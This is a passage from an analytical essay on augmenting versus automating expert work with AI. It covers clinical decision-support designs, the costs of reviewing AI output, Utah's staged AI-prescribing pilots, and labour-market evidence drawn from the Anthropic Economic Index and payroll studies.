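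The four designs also behave differently when somebody is wrong about the patient.

| Design | What the doctor sees | If the model is wrong | If the doctor is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process support | The tests that would narrow the forecast most | She may order a less useful test | A test result may correct her |
| Evaluative AI | Findings for and against each diagnosis she considers | She may give a finding too much or too little weight | Findings against her diagnosis may correct her |
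| Cognitive forcing | A risk score, after she has recorded her own view | The score may talk her out of the right answer | The score contradicts her directly |
| Metacognitive scaffold | Questions about what she has to decide | The questions need no risk estimate, so little changes | She may notice a gap, but has to fill it herself |

A design that can correct the doctor more directly can also mislead her more directly, so the best design depends partly on how often the model is right when they disagree.

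### Work that both can edit

Sometimes it is quicker for the AI to produce a draft, but the person may then only be able to accept it or throw it away. The computer scientist Jeffrey Heer proposed that people and AI work on the same editable material, so that a person can change an AI suggestion piece by piece. Matuschak, in a note on Heer's 2019 paper, describes the principle as shared representations, which either the person or the machine can create and which the machine can also use to interpret what the person does.

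Heer's slides, *Agency+Automation* (2018), illustrate this with data cleaning. An analyst would normally write a short program, run it on a small sample and inspect the output. In Heer's version, the analyst highlights part of the data, and the AI predicts which changes she might want to make. She previews the results, then chooses a change, adjusts it and confirms it. Each suggestion is code in a small programming language designed for the job, so she can edit it as if she had written it herself.

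Lindvall and Molin (2020) worked out a medical version in *Verification Staircase*. An expensive drug can stop some cancers from hiding from the immune system if enough of the tumour cells show a certain stain. The drug should work if more than 50% of the cells are stained, might work between 1% and 50%, and probably won't work below 1%. Pathologists can estimate the percentage by eye, which is fast but prone to error, or count cells, which is accurate but very slow.

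An AI can count the cells and report, say, 3%. If the pathologist doubts the figure and can't inspect it, she has to do the whole count herself. Lindvall and Molin call this a "verification cliff". It matters because a model with good average accuracy usually does badly on a long tail of cases.

They replaced the cliff with steps:

- At the top, the pathologist sees the overall percentage and its margin of error. If the whole range is far from a cut-off for treatment, she can accept it.
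- One step down, she sees small image patches in groups that look alike. If the model has misjudged a group, perhaps because this sample has taken up the stain more weakly than most, she corrects the whole group at once.
- Further down, she can drag single patches from one category to the other.
- At the bottom, she can still do the count by hand.

Every correction updates the overall percentage immediately. The grouping was introduced after an earlier version, which offered only single patches, failed. Near a cut-off, pathologists had to check so many patches to get a precise figure that they were overwhelmed and went back to counting by hand. Lindvall and Molin showed the new version to three pathologists, who were tentatively positive but wanted time alone with it to learn what kinds of mistakes it made.

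This principle suits work that divides into parts, such as a cell count or a computer program. It seems harder to apply to a diagnosis, which a doctor may not be able to correct in part. It is also the principle closest to automation, since a pathologist who stays at the top step only checks the AI's result.

### Facts about the case

Many developers try to make AI recommendations safer by explaining the model, typically by listing how much each input contributed to the score. The Epic sepsis alert had such a list, but it was so deep in the interface that only one of the six clinicians knew about it. Better placement might not have helped much. Miller cites experiments in which most people paid little attention to explanations, and one in which explanations with no useful content still persuaded people.

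When a model explains its risk score, the doctor has to work out why the software produced that score as well as why the patient is ill. The software could instead show her facts that help explain the illness. She learns little from reading that blood pressure contributed 12% of the score, and it would help her more to read that the patient's blood pressure has fallen steadily for two hours and that the patient takes a drug that lowers it.

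Lindvall and Molin followed this principle by leaving the model's workings out of their tool and using tissue images as the common language between pathologist and software. Pilots seem to have similar priorities. In a study of 32 pilots by Zhang, Feger and colleagues, three asked why the system recommended a particular airport, while 17 asked what its figures covered, for example whether the fuel remaining at an airport included the final reserve.

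Facts about the case can also mislead, because a person or a model must select them, and a model that has misread a patient may select the wrong ones. Some information about the model also seems worth having. Zhang, Feger and colleagues note that showing a model's confidence has repeatedly helped people judge when to rely on it, provided the confidence is accurate, which is hard to achieve. Explanations of the model remain useful to the engineers and regulators who have to find its faults.

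### Where the published lists agree and conflict

Several authors have drawn up general principles. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, thinks reasoning tools should suit the way people think, stop short of a conclusion, let users steer and try out possibilities, help them reason better, and work back and forth with them on the same task. Zhang and Reicherts describe four choices designers have to make: when to help, what kind of help to give, how much of their thinking users have to write down, and how much the tool slows users down. Tao An (2025), in *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?*, asks designers to fit help to the user's expertise, add friction where the stakes are high, train users' judgement, and measure the quality of the collaboration as well as the volume of output.

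Koon, Zhang and Reicherts agree that a tool should not normally open with a finished answer. Tankelevitch and colleagues, who summarised a 2025 workshop of 56 researchers and designers, found the same idea in the approaches they reviewed. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because these writers draw on one another. Zhang and Reicherts wrote their paper for that workshop, and Koon's case for pre-conclusive tools relies heavily on Miller. An is closer to the opposite view, since he assumes that the AI produces material and the expert directs and judges it. The 2026 white paper *When Does AI Augment Work?* is mostly about the organisation around the tool. Its requirements for accountability and for ways to recover from errors are compatible with any of the six principles.

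The sharpest conflict is between ease and friction. Koon wants tools that fit people as they are and don't force a particular way of reasoning on them, but also wants tools that challenge people to reason better. These aims conflict whenever a user would rather just have the answer. Tankelevitch and colleagues leave open whether reflection has to be difficult to be worthwhile. An's solution is to add friction in proportion to the stakes, but in an emergency department, where a large share of decisions are high-stakes, that would mean adding it often. The Epic alert forced staff to respond, but often after they had already made the decision, so it took up their time without making them think. An emergency doctor who already faced more than 20 interruptions an hour said that inaccurate alerts became background noise. To help, friction probably has to come before the decision and be rare enough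 for people to take it seriously.

The lists also differ on who should get which help. An would give novices prompts for checking the AI's output and experts a streamlined interface. The system would infer expertise from credentials, test tasks or the way people use it. Koon would let users direct the tool themselves, so engineers don't have to guess. In a companion paper, *Developing "Full Stack" Augmented Human Intelligence* (2025), Koon argues that even highly expert people don't automatically think critically, and suggests something as simple as a button that checks any text for faulty reasoning. Zhang, Feger and colleagues think restrained help suits pilots, who usually know what information they need, but that less expert users may need more guidance.

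There is a good case for a tool explaining less to experts, who don't need to be told what lactate is. The case for removing its checks on their work is much weaker. Tankelevitch and colleagues raise the possibility that long experience makes people less likely to see alternatives, and such experts might benefit more than novices from being challenged.

The evidence for these principles is uneven. Experiments support cognitive forcing, but mostly with lay people doing simple, artificial tasks. Process support and evaluative AI have each held up in controlled comparisons against recommendations, including one with professional pilots. The evidence for metacognitive scaffolds comes mainly from small exploratory studies. For editable work products and facts about the case, it comes from design experience, interviews and trials with a few experts.

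In their lists, Zhang and Reicherts draw on their own experiments, while Koon argues from earlier literature. An combines published studies with informal observations of 10 to 20 colleagues at a software company, which he uses to generate hypotheses, not to test them. His proposal to fit help to expertise has the least evidence, and he lists it among the questions still to be studied.

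## The case for letting AI do the whole task

All six principles assume that the expert should be the one who reaches the result. People who favour automation doubt this, arguing that experts often add mistakes, that their checking takes time, and that many people have no expert to turn to. They also argue that people can gradually give an AI more independence as it proves reliable. The argument about mistakes is by far the oldest, and was first made about simple formulas.

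### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of making a prediction from the same facts. A parole board, for instance, may want to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend from his age, criminal record and test results. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts and makes a judgement, while in the statistical method someone puts them into a formula based on past cases and accepts the answer. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and in all but one the formula did at least as well as the experts.

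Later comparisons supported this result. Grove and Meehl counted 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and called the formula "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the expert. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues published the standard meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, which found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. By their main count, the formula won in 63 studies, tied in 65 and lost in 8. Its share of clear wins ranged from 33% to 47%, depending on the analysis.

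Formulas and experts tied in nearly half the studies, so the usual summary that formulas beat experts is a little too strong. But a tie is good enough for someone who wants to automate, because using a formula costs much less than paying a psychiatrist.

The experts in these studies were good at gathering information but worse at combining it. A person may weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next, while a formula weighs them the same way every time. In Licklider's division of labour, the machine prepares the material and the person judges it. The prediction studies suggest the reverse, with people collecting the facts and a machine drawing the conclusion.

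One compromise is to show the expert the formula's answer and let her overrule it. The psychologists Leli and Filskov tried this in 1984 with the diagnosis of progressive brain disease from test scores. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% of cases without the formula and 75% with it. The formula alone was right in 83%, so the clinicians would have done better still by always accepting its answer.

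Some invented numbers show why overruling is so hard to do well. Suppose a formula is right about 80 patients in 100, and a doctor overrules it on 15. If she chose those 15 at random, she would on average correct 3 mistakes and spoil 12 right answers, which would leave 71 right. To gain anything, she has to find a group in which the formula is wrong at least 8 times out of 15, although it is wrong only 1 time in 5 overall. She may be a good doctor and still not be able to do that. (The pooled results of Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people with AI did worse than the better of the two, suggest that the problem has outlived the formulas.)

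Meehl himself supplied the best objection. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare to be in the formula, but anyone sensible would ignore its prediction. Experts notice facts like this, which matters in medicine because the rare cases are often the fatal ones.

The reply is that experts find too many exceptions. Almost every patient has something unusual about them, so a clinician who is free to make exceptions makes them too often. One remedy is to agree in advance on a short list of facts that send a case to a person, and to leave all other cases to the AI. Current AI can also use information that Meehl's formulas couldn't, since it can read about the broken leg in the patient's notes. I don't think this fully answers the objection, though.

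An AI can still fail on a patient unlike any in its training data, and a list drawn up in advance cannot include a danger nobody has thought of.

### What checking costs

Even if an expert's review adds no mistakes, it takes time. Whether AI saves time overall depends on four quantities: the minutes *T* that the task takes by hand, the minutes *R* needed to review the AI's result, the AI's error rate *e*, and the minutes *F* needed to repair an error. If the reviewer catches every error, the AI saves time when

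*R* + *e* × *F* < *T*

Suppose an engineer takes 30 minutes to write a maintenance report. Reviewing an AI's report takes her 10 minutes, and fixing a bad one takes 45, because she has to work out what went wrong as well as rewrite it.

| | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 50% | 5% |
| Review | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Average repair time per report | 22.5 minutes | 2.25 minutes |
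| Total | 32.5 minutes | 12.25 minutes |
| Compared with 30 minutes by hand | 2.5 minutes lost | 17.75 minutes saved |

The break-even point is an error rate of about 44%. Below that, the AI saves time even though the engineer reads every word.

With the strong system, however, she spends more than 80% of her remaining time on review, mostly of reports with nothing wrong in them. She spends 200 minutes reading 20 reports for each error she finds, then 45 minutes repairing it. At an error rate of 1%, finding and repairing one error would take more than 17 hours. Review is worthwhile only if a missed error would do more harm than the loss of 17 hours of an engineer's time. A mistake about an aircraft engine could easily do that much harm, but one in a routine note about office heating probably couldn't. As AI makes fewer errors, the case for checking everything gets weaker for more tasks.

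The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the engineer misses half the errors, she has to read twice as many reports for each error she catches. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people tend to be poor at watching for rare failures.

Some tasks take as long to check as to do. To check whether software was right to call a mammogram normal, a radiologist has to read the mammogram herself. *R* is then no smaller than *T*, and the software cannot save her any time unless she can leave some scans unread, as Vara's autonomous triage allows.

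Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, develop a more general version for a whole organisation. They add a price for risk to the cost of each worker and each AI system. The risks include mistakes, absence and resignations for people, and unreliability, rule breaches and damage to reputation for AI. In their basic model, the worker or AI system with the lowest total cost gets the entire task, and sharing it makes sense only if the costs are equal or some rule requires a human share. But this result depends on their assumption that costs add up, which excludes the possibility that supporters of augmentation care about most, that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone.

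A deeper difficulty is that an error rate depends on what counts as an error. This is easy to define for a cell count, but much harder for the treatment of a frail man who would give up some months of life, though not too many, to stay at home, and who changes his mind when his daughter visits. A good doctor works out what he wants by talking to him. An AI that aimed only at survival could have an excellent survival rate and still treat him badly.

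Supporters of automation can answer that doctors also disagree about such goals and often guess wrongly what a patient wants. They can also propose dividing the work, so that AI does the parts whose goals people can state and check, and the doctor and patient settle the rest. That division seems right, but supporters who propose it concede that AI should not do all of such a task.

### Patients with no expert to see

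Someone who can't get a doctor's appointment may get no treatment at all without an AI, so the AI can help them even if it doesn't match a specialist. Augmentation does less for this person because it makes each doctor better or faster, but the patient still has to reach one.

Utah officials make this argument for letting AI prescribe. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the state has too few health workers, long waits and high prices. The state began with repeat prescriptions, which account for roughly 80% of all medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). In that first pilot, Doctronic's AI can renew a prescription but not start one or change a dose.

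In a new pilot that goes further, an app from the New York company Nolla Health examines people with acne and prescribes a treatment. It costs $4.99 a month and takes 10 to 15 minutes, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, told KSL that dermatologists could then spend less time on basic acne and more on melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

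But an appointment does more than produce a prescription. A dermatologist who sees a patient about spots may notice a mole on her neck that she never thought to mention. The American Medical Association has similarly warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that repeat prescriptions "aren't routine checkboxes". Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* also points to possible risks with drugs that may need frequent dose changes and with patients whose condition can change quickly.

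The strength of the access argument depends on who signs up. If the app fails to notice a mole, a patient who would never have had an appointment loses nothing, but one who cancelled hers because the app was cheaper loses the chance that a doctor would have noticed it. A low price will attract both groups, and Nolla could help to find out how large each is by asking its users when they last saw a doctor.

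### Acne prescriptions in Utah

The Nolla pilot is also the clearest current example of automation in stages. It began on 5 October 2026 and runs for a year. Normally only a licensed professional may prescribe, but Utah's AI office and the state's licensing division can jointly relax a state rule for one company for a limited time to test the effects.

The task is narrow. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI may treat only low-risk acne and prescribe only creams and other skin treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. Under "hard stops" agreed in advance, it must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

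A patient proves her identity, gives consent, fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles. The AI then chooses from treatment plans that people have already approved. It can't invent one, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains. Doctors' involvement shrinks as the pilot goes on:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors do | Minimum length |
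|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a hand-over to a doctor | None given |

These details come from the company's account, as ABC News reported it. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the final sample as weekly, but the state's rules also list it as monthly.

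To move up a stage, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve in writing. The company must report any severe harm or critical failure within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every prescription. Given the stages' minimum lengths, the third stage can't begin before 28 December 2026, so the pilot has not yet tested the AI with only light supervision.

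In terms of the break-even calculation, the state requires a lot of review at first and less as it learns more about the error rate. If one review takes 3 minutes, doctors spend 6 minutes on each patient in the first stage, 3 in the second and an average of about 20 seconds in the third. Only the third stage would free much of a dermatologist's day.

The weak point is again rare cases. Suppose 1 patient in 1,000 has a dangerous condition that looks like acne. The chance of at least one such patient is about 10% among the first 100 patients and 39% among 500. The AI could therefore pass both stages with a perfect record without being tested on such a patient. Nolla would presumably reply that it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, as Fadul told KSL, and that a mistake with a skin cream is usually easy to reverse. The second point is stronger, but it supports starting with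 acne and would not apply to heart drugs.

The 95% target is also less demanding than it sounds. Nolla had already reported that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. The doctors judge a prescription that the AI has already written, so some of their agreement may be overreliance. A better test would have them prescribe first, then compare their choice with the AI's. It would also help to know how often two doctors agree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers in the Doctronic pilot agreed with the AI as often as with one another. This comparison is more informative than any fixed percentage, although agreement with doctors still doesn't show that patients got better.

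Utah has settled more of the question of who answers for a mistake than critics sometimes suggest. Every prescription goes out under a human doctor's licence, patients can still sue for malpractice, and Nolla must have insurance or funds that cover harm from the AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm.

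So an injured patient would have someone to sue. This may not be fair to the doctor, who in the third stage won't have looked at most of the prescriptions that carry her name. Federal law is unsettled too. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether the app is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The state says its pilots don't interfere with the FDA's authority, but that doesn't answer her question.

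Staged automation also requires someone willing to stop it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused, noting in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal. But it now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs before Doctronic can advance, instead of 250 in total. It also took two drugs off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

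Boyd says that Doctronic's AI has mostly erred by being too cautious, sending doctors decisions that were not controversial. This is safer than referring too few cases, but each unnecessary referral takes up a doctor's time, and a company that wants to save that time will be tempted to make its AI less cautious. Fadul already hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and sees promise in urinary infections, influenza and radiology. A good record with acne would be little evidence that the AI could handle any of those, so doctors would have to start again by approving every case in each new area.

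## The case that augmentation and automation cannot be kept apart

The acne pilot in Utah is hard to classify as either augmentation or automation. Doctors check every prescription at the start, and the record of those checks could let the AI work with much less checking later. Some researchers think most workplaces are like this, and that the choice between augmentation and automation is badly framed. Some of them argue that each approach leads to the other, others that the same software replaces one worker and helps another, and others that a machine can do more without the person losing control.

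### How each leads to the other

In *Artificial Intelligence and Management* (2021), the management scholars Sebastian Raisch and Sebastian Krakowski described an "automation–augmentation paradox". They began with three popular business books that advised companies to favour augmentation. They argued that managers can't simply follow that advice because augmentation and automation depend on each other, over time and across tasks.

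Suppose a bank wants software to screen job applicants. For a year its recruiters work alongside the software, correcting its rankings and explaining what they look for. This is augmentation, but it also gives the bank the rules and examples it needs to automate the screening. A few years later the jobs have changed and the software is picking the wrong people, so recruiters have to come back to develop new criteria.

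Automating one task also changes the tasks around it. Anthropic, whose own staff use Claude heavily, is an extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Instead, they took on what the company calls "meta-work", building tools to keep track of the agents and monitoring what they do. Agents waiting for a person caused 80% of delays in Claude sessions, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

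The tasks left to people may be better or worse than the old mix. In January 2026 Anthropic calculated what some jobs would look like without the tasks it saw people giving to Claude. Travel agents would lose the complicated planning and keep the ticket purchases and payments. Property managers would lose the bookkeeping and keep the contract negotiations. (This is arithmetic on lists of tasks, and nobody observed it happening to real travel agents.)

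Raisch and Krakowski warned that leaning too far towards either augmentation or automation sets off a self-reinforcing cycle that harms the company and society. This could happen at the bank if it lets its recruiters go once the screening works, because nobody would be left who can tell when the criteria are out of date.

Their paper is theoretical, so it can't establish how often augmentation turns into automation or how long that takes. The word "paradox" also overstates what the paper shows. Supervising a junior doctor leads to her practising alone, and a bad mistake may lead back to supervision, but hospitals have no trouble telling supervised practice from independent practice.

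### Who gains when a scarce skill becomes cheap

Whether a technology automates or augments work can also depend on which worker one considers. London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the city's streets, and digital maps now give the same knowledge to anyone with a phone. In *Automation versus augmentation*, Goldfarb, Gans and Agarwal treat this as plain automation, because the map copies a human skill more cheaply, and they say taxi drivers' wages have fallen as a result. But the maps, together with ride-hailing apps, have let many other people do the same job. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people now drive for Uber alone. Many drive only a few hours a week, so the headcount overstates the increase in work.

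The three economists expect something similar in medicine. In 2021 the United States had about 760,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons and three million for registered nurses. Diagnosis is perhaps the main skill that sets doctors apart. If AI could diagnose, doctors might lose much of their advantage, while nurses could take on work that only doctors can do now.

Some invented numbers show how this could raise pay overall. A region has 100 doctors and 400 nurses. An appointment takes a doctor an hour, of which 20 minutes is diagnosis, and brings in $150. A nurse earns $300 a day doing other work. Then software takes over the diagnosis, so that an appointment takes 40 minutes and either a doctor or a nurse can handle it. With so many more appointments on offer, the price drops to $50. (The example leaves out the cost of the software and assumes that every nurse switches.)

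| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments in an eight-hour day | 800 | 6,000 |
| A doctor's daily earnings | $1,200 | $600 |
| A nurse's daily earnings | $300 | $600 |
| Total earnings of all 500 | $240,000 | $300,000 |

The doctors' pay halves, the nurses' pay doubles, and the total rises by a quarter. But this result depends heavily on the price. At $25 an appointment, a nurse would still earn $300 a day and have no reason to switch, and a doctor's pay would also fall to $300. So the argument works only where a great many people want the service and can't get it now. That may well be true of medical appointments, but it is less obviously true of, say, corporate tax advice.

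Goldfarb and colleagues call the good outcome a "Turing Transformation", in reply to Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap. They accept that the trap is possible. In their model, wages can fall if all the workers are already skilled and the AI is expensive, or if a lot is lost by splitting up a job that one person used to do.

Critics of the distinction also cite the history of computing against augmentation's supporters. Personal computers came out of Engelbart's tradition and did things people couldn't do. But they mostly helped educated workers who were already well paid, and they displaced bookkeepers and clerical workers, which widened the wage gap. For inequality, whose skills a machine copies or strengthens matters more than whether its designers meant to augment anyone.

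I find this argument convincing about pay, but it does not show that the two designs are the same. A nurse who passes on the software's diagnosis has not made one herself, so she is augmented only in the economist's sense that her work is now worth more. The argument also gives no reassurance to the doctor, whose skill is the one at stake.

### More automation and more control

Both arguments are based on the assumption that when the machine does more of a task, the person does less. So is the ten-step scale of automation from 1978, on which the human's part shrinks at each step. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejected that assumption in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He proposed two separate scales, one for how much the computer automates and one for how much control the person has, and argued that designers should often aim high on both.

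A phone camera is one of his examples. It sets focus and exposure automatically, which once took skill, but the photographer still frames the picture, chooses the moment, looks at the result and can change the settings. An airbag is also highly automated, but it leaves no room for human control because nobody could react in time. A piano has almost no automation and gives the player full control.

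Lindvall and Molin's cell-counting tool would score high on both of Shneiderman's scales, since the pathologist can correct the AI's count at any level. But if she accepts the overall percentage, she has had full control without counting anything. Control may also have little value if people seldom use it. The scales show that a person can still make the decision when a task is automated, but not that she can do the reasoning for a step the machine has already done, which is what supporters of augmentation care about.

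### How Anthropic sorts conversations

If augmentation and automation are distinct, it should be possible to tell which one people are doing by looking at how they use AI. The largest public attempt to do this is the Anthropic Economic Index. Anthropic has Claude sort anonymised transcripts into five types, which the company then groups into automation and augmentation.

| Type | What the person does | Anthropic's group |
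|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, with very little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Has Claude do a task, then reports back what went wrong or needs changing | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on something with Claude over several turns | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks Claude to explain something | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check or improve her own work | Augmentation |

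Directive use is clearly automation, and validation is clearly augmentation, because the person has already done the work being checked. Learning usually counts as augmentation too, although someone can ask for an explanation and paste it straight into a report.

Feedback loops and task iteration, in the middle of the table, are hard to tell apart, although Anthropic counts the first as automation and the second as augmentation. Its June 2026 report gives an example of a feedback loop in which a person asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. But in the January report, words such as "edit", "rewrite" and "revise" were typical of task iteration. In both cases, Claude produces the text and the person reacts to it. If the test is who produces the result, much task iteration is automation, even though the person reviews the work and asks for changes. *The AI Skills Shift*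 counted feedback loops as augmentation, which helps to explain why it found so much augmentation.

A transcript also leaves out most of the job. It can't show what the person worked out before she started typing, whether she used the answer, or whether she is a student or has 20 years of experience. A doctor might spend an hour forming her own view of a case and then ask Claude for a summary, and the record would show only delegation. In traffic from the programming interface, each record is a request from a company's software, and it doesn't show whether anyone later reads the result in another program.

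### Chat and the programming interface

With those limits in mind, the shares have moved like this:

| Date of the data | Chat: augmentation | Chat: automation | Chat: directive use only | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% | Not yet tracked |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% | 77% automation, 12% augmentation |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% | Still mostly automation |

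(The rows don't add up to 100% because some conversations fit neither group.)

In August 2025, people seemed to be learning to hand over whole tasks. Three months later, much of that change had reversed. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as memory between conversations and file creation, might have encouraged people to collaborate more. It still thought the underlying trend was towards automation. That may be right, but three readings that rise and then fall are weak evidence of a trend.

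It is also unclear whether the later figures for chat measure the same thing as the early ones. The Decoder reports that by February 2026 coding was moving from chat to the programming interface, where Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, made up a growing share of use. If 50 of 100 chats are automated and 20 of those move to Claude Code, automation falls to 30 of the 80 remaining chats, or 37.5%, although nobody is automating less.

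The main text of the June 2026 report compares the same kind of work in different products. This is more useful than an overall split between augmentation and automation, which the text does not give.

### Thirteen rounds or one prompt

For that report, Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Translations and calculations scored lowest, because the source text or the sum largely determines the answer. Apps, games and presentations scored high, because someone has to choose among many possibilities.

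Autonomy in this sense differs from automation. Someone who has Claude translate a contract and never looks at the translation has automated the whole task, but Claude had few choices to make. In contrast, someone who spends an afternoon building a game with Claude may argue about the large choices and still leave hundreds of small ones to Claude.

Anthropic then compared Claude Code with two other products, ordinary chat and Cowork (a tool for longer office tasks). Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 kinds of output. The average gap was 0.37 points. About two thirds of it arose because people handed over more of the same task, and the rest came from people making different things.

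Blog posts are the clearest case. The median conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. The requests were similar, so the product seems to have made much of the difference. Claude Code sessions use Anthropic's stronger models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when the company compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models.

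This supports the third view in one way, since "writing a blog post with AI" can be augmentation or automation depending on how the person does it. It also counts against the view, because the two ways of working looked very different when measured. It is unclear from the numbers whether Claude Code changed people's habits or attracted people who already liked to delegate. Someone who sends a single prompt might also have spent all morning writing a detailed outline to include in it.

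Work from better-paid occupations is closer to Shneiderman's combination. Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn in conversations about the highest-paid third of work as in those about the lowest-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic thinks this looks more like augmentation than displacement. It might be, but a count of turns doesn't show whether a lawyer is developing an argument or asking for the same correction a fourth time.

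The company also linked the sessions of about 9,700 users to a survey. Those who used Claude in the most automated way were the most optimistic about their own pay, job security and chances of finding another job. Enthusiasts may delegate more, and people who have already lost work to AI are unlikely to be in a sample of its regular users. The optimism did not extend to everyone, as over a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job within a year.

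### Young workers on the payroll

Payroll records give some reason for that worry. Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied data from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). In the first version, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since generative AI came into wide use. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

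They then used the Anthropic Economic Index to divide occupations by type of use. The declines in young workers' employment were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate, with no similar decline where people mostly used it to augment. If this result holds up, it is the best evidence that the distinction matters outside the laboratory, because a division based on how people use a chatbot would have identified the jobs where employers were hiring fewer beginners.

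Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped hiring at about the time ChatGPT appeared, which could explain some of the results. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues partly answered this objection by comparing workers within the same company, and they got similar results when they left out technology firms. But companies of all kinds may still have cut junior programmers first for reasons unrelated to AI. Coding made up as much as 40% of Claude chats in early 2025, so the data on how people use AI also came disproportionately from programming. The study also relies on the index's doubtful distinction between feedback loops and task iteration.

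Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, used the same index, covering 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth in highly exposed occupations was 6.7% lower after 2023. Their employment result is compatible with the payroll study's, since a fall among the youngest workers could disappear in an average over all ages. The results on pay are harder to reconcile, because the payroll study found that companies had adjusted mainly by changing the number of workers rather than their pay. Edlich and Slok also found the largest effect among low-paid service workers. I wouldn't expect AI to affect them first, so I suspect that something else was affecting their wages. The paper didn't separate automation from augmentation, so it can't confirm or refute what the payroll study found about that difference.

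A recent summary of the Stanford research is more cautious than the original headlines. In *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, Neely (2026) writes that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations has lagged behind that of their peers, mostly because of weaker hiring, and that the researchers leave open how much of this AI caused.

### How companies reorganise work

Interviews can show what employers were trying to do, which payroll records can't. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. Two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while ten were hiring more and only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Anthropic interviewed its own customers and chose them for variety, so these counts don't give rates for the whole economy.

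The most valuable uses often involved rearranging people's work around the AI. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, describes two ways companies did this. Some broadened jobs so that one person could handle a process from beginning to end. Others moved staff to tasks that had become bottlenecks, such as reviewing code now that AI could write it so quickly. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, quotes the study in his headline as saying that jobs moved toward tasks "that AI can't yet accomplish". If AI becomes able to do those tasks, companies may have to move people again.

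This closely matches what Raisch and Krakowski described, where automating one task creates human work next to it. The interviews also support Goldfarb and colleagues. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a quality inspector at a chemical plant with no programming experience built software to monitor filtration rates. Claude automated the programmer's skill, so an inspector who knew a lot about filtration could do more with that knowledge.

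The benefit can also go to people who were already well off. One company decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. The executives gained a skill, but the decision removed a way for juniors to enter the profession. Neely points out that junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing those queries and defending them.

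### Where the line can still be drawn

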